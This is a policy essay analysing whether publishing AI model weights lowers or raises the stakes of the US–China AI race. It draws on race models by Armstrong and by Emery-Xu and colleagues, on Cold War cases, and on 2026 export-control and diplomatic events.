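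Protecting weights better could therefore make states race harder, because the winner would keep its advantage for longer and the loser would have more to fear. Better security may still be worthwhile, because it also keeps dangerous models away from criminals and widens the gap between the leader and its rivals. In the Armstrong model, a wider gap makes the leader more careful and higher enmity makes it less careful, so better security could make the leader either more or less careful overall.

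Theft might also come too late to change the stakes. If a state needs 12 months of sole access to a model to gain a lasting military advantage, theft of the weights after three months would prevent that, but by 18 months the state could already have the advantage.

Two states with the same weights can still be unequal, because a state with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of the model. This matters if military strength comes from having millions of AI agents at work. China's shortage of chips would therefore hold it back even if it had a copy of the best American model.

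### A state can keep its best model

Voluntary release differs from theft because the leader chooses what to give away. Spies target the model a state most wants to keep. A government that supports open weights can still hold back anything that would give it a decisive advantage, and it has the strongest reason to do so when the stakes are highest.

A rival will take into account the chance that the leader keeps its model secret. Suppose the rival's harm from losing the race would be 100 if the winning model were secret and 20 if it were published. If the rival sees a 10% chance that the leader would publish, its expected harm from losing is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, only slightly less than 100. For open release to lower the stakes much, rivals would need to be able to count on it, and no state has promised it.

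Recent government behaviour suggests that open weights do not lower the stakes between states. The American government briefly restricted foreigners' access to Claude Fable in June 2026. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

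A formal proposal followed on 16 October. China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations
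- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or usage.

No Chinese model had met the first condition by 20 October, because the largest training runs had used only about a fifth of the required calculations, by Epoch AI's estimate. Four had met the second, including Kimi K3. The draft also bans some things outright, including AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure.

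The draft makes large exceptions for open technology. China's commerce ministry said that technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls, and that exports for open-source development could get automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The draft hasn't stopped open releases, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size limit, on 4 November. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argues that Beijing is allowing open releases for now while making clear that it can stop them.

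Chinese developers are also holding back the abilities that matter most to armies and intelligence services. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent, like Moonshot, reduced the hacking ability of its newest model before release, and that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. If this continues, published models will make states more equal in office work and programming than in military and intelligence abilities. Open weights could then lower the economic stakes of the race but leave most of the military stakes in place.

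### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

The July 2026 open letter defending open weights started with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, according to Fortune (2026). The later list also includes Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) warns against relying on a few closed models. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice, and if a whole economy depends on a handful of them, each becomes a single point of failure. A few suppliers would also control a critical technology. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers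 more computing power, and to avoid restricting open models too early.

The letter's signatories want America to lead, but they measure leadership by how widely AI spreads through factories, hospitals, farms and schools rather than by who has the single best model. They don't claim in the letter that open weights would calm the rivalry with China. Their measure would imply lower stakes if governments adopted it, because Chinese hospitals can use AI without making American hospitals worse, whereas two countries can't both have military superiority.

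In Anthropic's reply, published three days later, Dario Amodei denied ever having supported a ban on open-weight models and called the ones without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He argues that the most dangerous model might go only to China's army and its Ministry of State Security, so the danger doesn't depend on whether Chinese companies publish other models or American companies use them.

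Anthropic wants chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests rather than a ban. Amodei also disputed the claim that open access necessarily favours defenders. He wrote that an AI model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

Amodei's point about secrecy is strong, but published models can still affect how far ahead a secret one is. Suppose a government's secret model scores 120. If the best public model scores 90, the gap is 30 points, compared with 60 if the best public model scores 60. A better public model narrows the gap only if the secret model would have scored 120 anyway. If the government builds on whatever is public and adds 30 points, better public models don't reduce the gap.

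His own proposals could also raise the stakes for China. Chip controls are meant to preserve an American lead, and Chinese leaders may fear a lasting American advantage as much as he fears a Chinese one. The higher stakes could cancel out the benefit of a wider gap, as they could with better protection of weights.

Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its closed-model business. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) points out that Nvidia benefits if many companies train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind.

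### Open models as national policy

American officials have seen open weights as both a risk and an advantage for some time. A report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned that other countries could use published American models to strengthen their armies and intelligence services, but it also listed closer cooperation with allies and developing countries as a benefit. By the time Transformer published *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Washington was treating advanced open-weight models as geostrategically valuable.

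Since the release of Kimi K3, American officials have tried to support open models in general while opposing Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that the government supports open-source AI but that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to TechRadar. He threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that use distillation to steal technology. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused the United States of politicising technology and smearing Chinese companies on groundless pretexts.

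In a joint report on Chinese models published in November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China concluded that China distributes open weights as a strategy to make other countries dependent on it, and that it has begun to make money from this. The committees compare the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

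The comparison is only partly convincing. Beijing can't switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded. China's power lies mainly in withholding the next version, which matters more the faster AI improves.

It is also hard to tell how much of this is strategy. Moonshot has its own reasons to publish, including a shortage of chips to serve its customers. Xi Jinping called for open source at an AI conference in Shanghai in July, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi called for AI to be secure and controllable in the same speech. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Homeland Security News Wire sees the organization as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad, and potentially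 to ration it.

### Competing to be the most open

States have begun to compete over open release. *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*, an Indian Express editorial about Meta's Muse Spark Open, describes a second contest, over whose open model developers everywhere will build on. The winner could shape technical standards and sell the products around them. Just Security similarly argues that export controls may gain time but can no longer decide who leads in AI, and that America should worry about remaining the main platform for AI development.

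So far, the American government's part in this contest consists mostly of proposals. The House committees want a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that China doesn't supply the whole world.

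Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. This would be more reliable than voluntary release, but it wouldn't cover the laboratories' best models, so it would do little to reassure a rival government about those.

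A contest over adoption should be less dangerous than one over military superiority. Several countries' models can each have millions of users, and a country that falls behind can try again with its next release. Countries that publish no models can benefit too, although the Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe would only swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

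But this contest can still push companies to release models earlier. China's draft controls exempt technology that is already public, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot doesn't seem to have hurried, since it published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights after a normal wait.

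## Can open release stop rivals from misjudging each other?

Governments sometimes race because they overestimate a rival. American physicists worked on the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first, and nobody in Washington knew how far along the German project was. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

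A published AI model could make this kind of mistake less likely, because anyone can test it. An American official who wants to know how good Kimi K3.1 Pro is doesn't have to rely on spies or Moonshot's advertising.

Political scientists have studied misjudgment between rivals for decades, though often about motives rather than capability. Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that states tend to be too pessimistic about why a rival is arming. A state that arms only to protect itself then looks aggressive, so its rival arms too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Andrew Kydd later built formal models of arms races in which each state is unsure how bad the other thinks a war would be. Releasing an AI model's weights could correct a rival's mistake about capability, but nobody can read motives or willingness to fight from the weights. Emery-Xu and colleagues ask when correcting mistakes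 about capability makes a race safer.

### Learning where the rival stands

Their model has two states and uses the same capability, safety level and enmity as the Armstrong model, but it adds luck. The state with the better performance (capability minus safety) has better odds without being certain to win:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

The lead is how far a state's performance exceeds its rival's, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win, whatever the lead, and if *m* is very large, the slightest lead is enough to win.

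The analysis compares three cases. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In the second, each knows only its own. In the third, both capabilities are public.

Suppose the capabilities are public and the two states are exactly level, with the same safety level *s*. If one of them cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 times the cut. Winning is better than losing by *s* times enmity, so that is what the extra chance is worth. But the cut also makes its own technology more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

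safety = 2 ÷ (m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1

The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety of two states that know they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 |

For level rivals, knowing the truth is harmless if luck matters a lot and disastrous if it doesn't.

States that are far apart in capability react differently. In a race without luck, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is again 0.9, a state of average capability chooses a safety level of 0.38 if it doesn't know its rival's capability. It lowers that to 0 if it learns that the two are equally capable, but raises it to 0.56 if it learns that it is 0.5 ahead.

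Public knowledge therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous. With these values for capability and enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer on average than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and riskier above that. The two states' capabilities differ by 0.48 on average in this example. With that gap and a decisiveness of 6, the stronger state would win about 95% of the time if both were equally careful, so luck already matters little when public knowledge becomes the riskier condition.

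Luck matters less to the result when capabilities are private. A weak state that doesn't know how strong its rival is keeps taking risks as decisiveness falls, and wins more often by luck. When capabilities are public, two close rivals both see that cutting corners now gains them little and quickly become more careful.

The race is always at least as safe when states know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, as when each knows only its own. But real states usually have some idea of what they can build, so the case where they know nothing is more of a benchmark than a policy.

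### Why Armstrong and colleagues found that information does harm

Armstrong and colleagues warned that teams can become more reckless as they learn more about one another's capabilities. They assumed that the best performer always wins, which is the same as unlimited decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that their own model becomes the Armstrong model in that case, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

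Even without luck, public knowledge can reduce the risk of disaster. In the earlier example with two teams and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster was 42% when everyone knew all the capabilities and 56% when each team knew only its own. If the range of capabilities were twice as wide, public knowledge would be riskier, with a 23% chance of disaster compared with 19% without it. Low-capability winners cause most of the danger when capabilities are private, and as the range widens, they become rare faster than the close races that cause the danger when capabilities are public.

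Whether published weights should calm the AI race therefore depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while researchers are still looking for a workable approach and high once they are refining one. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It invested heavily, and later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

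AI has some features of both periods. Developers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more computing power, which suggests high decisiveness. But the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since early 2024, so a small lead has not been decisive for long. If one more advance could give a state a lasting military advantage, decisiveness would be much higher near the end of the race than it is now. In that case, published weights could calm the race today but make it more dangerous later.

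States act on their beliefs about how decisive the race is, and those beliefs can be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can lead to corner-cutting. Their example in 2023 was the excitement about large language models, which now looks more justified than it did then.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, and luck plays no part, with the same range and enmity as before. Each state chooses a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's precautions matter, but 0.44 if the loser's matter equally. A state's caution protects it less when the other side can also cause a disaster, and better information doesn't remove this effect. Open weights bring the world closer to the second case, because thousands of people can run a trailing developer's model.

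### A missile gap and a satellite

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War technology races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and could have hundreds by 1959. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had 4 such missiles, while the United States had 40.

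The missile gap is the best case for open release, because a test that anyone could run would have exposed Khrushchev's bluff. But the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it learned that he was bluffing. Plans already under way may explain some of this build-up. Still, the episode is better evidence that races start when rivals misjudge each other than that accurate information stops them.

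The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is a case where learning of a rival's progress did harm, by speeding up the race. President Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet work on satellites and given the American programme a low priority. Once everyone had seen Sputnik, he raised the programme's priority, and the first American satellite flew less than four months later.

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990, and because rivals didn't know how far it had got, they didn't race to match it. Brazil and Argentina had the skills to build nuclear weapons but chose not to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to everyone knowing how far ahead the nuclear powers were. North Korea knew this too but built weapons anyway, which they attribute to high enmity. Stafford and colleagues similarly find that a hostile state may gamble because it is behind. The nuclear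 cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because they were chosen with the theory in mind and each country had many other reasons for what it did.

### What outsiders can learn from weights

Outsiders can test published weights to establish a minimum for the developer's capabilities. If a government downloads a model and finds that it can do something, the developer could do it too by the day of release. The test can't establish a maximum, because the developer may have a better model that it hasn't released.

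A published model shows people who underrate its developer that they are wrong, but it corrects those who overrate the developer only if they believe that the developer publishes its best work. This limit matters because the original argument was about overrating a rival. If the German government had published its work on fission in 1942, American officials might well have suspected that it was hiding something better.

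Moonshot comes closest to meeting that condition, but it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. A foreign intelligence service that relied on the published weights would therefore underestimate how capable a hacking model Moonshot could build. China's proposed export controls could make published models even less representative of what Chinese developers have.

Outsiders' first tests of a published model can also miss abilities that a better prompt, more computing power or some fine-tuning might bring out. But weights have one advantage over a developer's service, because a government can keep testing them for years without its rival's knowledge.

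Rivals can't check some facts about a model by testing its released weights. According to Scientific American, an open-weight release can leave a model's data and development history opaque. That history includes the cost of development, which was the subject of the best-known misjudgment of an open model.

### DeepSeek's training bill

DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, in December 2024. Its technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The report stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. When R1 became famous a month later, many Americans nevertheless took the figure as the full cost of building a frontier model, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% in a day.

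The figure is plausible for what it covered. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, that takes about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

This works out to about 330 trillion calculations a second per chip over 2.788 million chip hours. That is roughly a third of an H800's top speed at 16-bit precision, which is ordinary for a large training run. But outsiders can check only the 37 billion active parameters against the weights. They have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens and the chip hours, and the weights contain no record of earlier experiments.

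Americans drew two main conclusions from R1. The first was that Chinese developers were closer than most people had thought. Anyone could test that, and it proved right, since Chinese open models have stayed within months of the American frontier. The second, that advanced AI would now need far less money and far fewer chips, has held up less well. Since then the largest American technology companies have raised their data-centre spending to record levels, and Moonshot has had to turn customers away for lack of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Chinese laboratories talk about their shortage of computing power "all the time".

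Drawing the correct conclusion from R1 wasn't necessarily calming. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment, and the comparison fits the Emery-Xu model well. In both cases Americans learned that a rival was closer than they had believed, which is a reason to cut corners in a decisive race. Altman promised within days to bring releases forward, although, as with o3-mini, it is hard to show how much that changed.

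### Reading Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, before anyone outside the company could download the model, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable and floated a ban on Chinese models.

Until then, people had to judge K3 by Moonshot's own benchmark results and by what they could see through its service. In those results, K3 usually beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but lost to Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on some tests. Scientific American read them cautiously, as evidence that K3 was one of the strongest models but not that it had passed the American leaders. Axios, citing a web-page coding test, announced that China had erased America's lead.

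The British and American government tests supported the cautious reading, since K3 scored well below the leading models at hacking. Moonshot's own figures gave roughly the right overall ranking, so independent tests mattered most for hacking, where headlines gave little guidance and a government has the most to lose from a mistake.

Testers who have the same weights can still disagree. The American institute put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while the British institute put it about five months behind. They measured different things, and both may be right. But what matters in the Emery-Xu model is whether a government is "close" to a rival or "far" ahead, and a government could find support for either view in these estimates.

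The accusation that Moonshot had distilled Fable was even harder to test. A model trained on another model's answers may imitate that model's style, but so may one trained on web pages full of those answers.

Even officials who think they are ahead don't seem to relax. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That doesn't seem to fit the theory that a distant leader will use its advantage to be more careful, though a lead in chips isn't the same as a lead in models, and one interview is thin evidence.

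So far, open release has also informed one side much more than the other. American and British officials can download the best Chinese models and examine them directly. Chinese officials can do that only with weaker American models, such as Muse Spark Open or Ergo. They can study the strongest ones only through a service that may not be sold in China, and they can only guess at the models that American companies haven't released. If the worst danger is that Beijing overrates a secret American project, Chinese open weights do nothing to prevent it.

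### Talking to each other

Governments can also try to prevent misunderstandings by talking to each other. In 2023, China and the United States first agreed to hold talks on AI, and they met in Geneva in May 2024, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). That November, their leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI.

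The next round took place in September 2026, during trade consultations led by Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; CCTV News). Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood the channel was already running.

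On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This is the kind of problem Jervis described. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would help each government interpret the other's test results, but the exchange would not include the results themselves.

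Six days later, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

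Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor the other's compliance. Published weights wouldn't help with monitoring, because the same model can be used either to advise a general or to replace one.

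### Release, inspection or private disclosure

A state can help its rival judge it correctly without publishing anything, by letting inspectors test its models on its own premises or by sharing test results privately with the other government.

| Method | What the rival can learn | What else the rival gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | What the published model can do | A copy of the model | The best model may stay secret |
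| Inspection | What any model shown to inspectors can do | Perhaps some trade secrets | A state can hide a model or a data centre |
| Private disclosure | Whatever the other side chooses to share | Little | The rival may not believe it |

The main difference is that open release gives rivals a copy of the AI model. In the Emery-Xu model, information changes only what states know about their capabilities, but publishing weights can also change the capabilities themselves. In the earlier race without luck, a state of average capability chose a safety level of 0.38 when it knew nothing about its rival. If inspectors confirmed that it was 0.5 ahead, it would choose 0.56. If it instead published its model, and its rival learned enough from the weights to reduce the gap to 0.3, it would choose 0.33, slightly lower than if neither side had learned anything.

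A release by the follower is less risky in this respect, because the leader has less to learn from it. If a state that is 0.5 behind publishes its best model and the leader gains nothing, the leader chooses 0.56, as it would after an inspection. Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers that trail the American leaders, so releases by followers are the more common case today. The result would be less favourable if the weights helped a third state get close to the leader.

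States also have reasons to hide their capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise work by Kydd in which a state that looks weak builds up its weapons in secret to get a better bargain later. They also describe research in which states keep their capabilities private for the same reason, even when this makes war more likely. But refusing inspection has drawbacks. South Africa wouldn't let international inspectors into its nuclear reactors, which made the United States suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel.

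Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states could share technology or make payments to identify rivals that are too weak to compete and persuade them not to race. This approach would suit a country well behind the leaders better than it would suit China, which is close enough to the frontier to have a reason to keep racing.

Open weights could still make inspection easier to start. Before either government let the other inspect an unreleased model, both could run the same tests on a published one, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and compare results. Neither would have to reveal a secret, and if their results differed, they could find out why on a model both already had.
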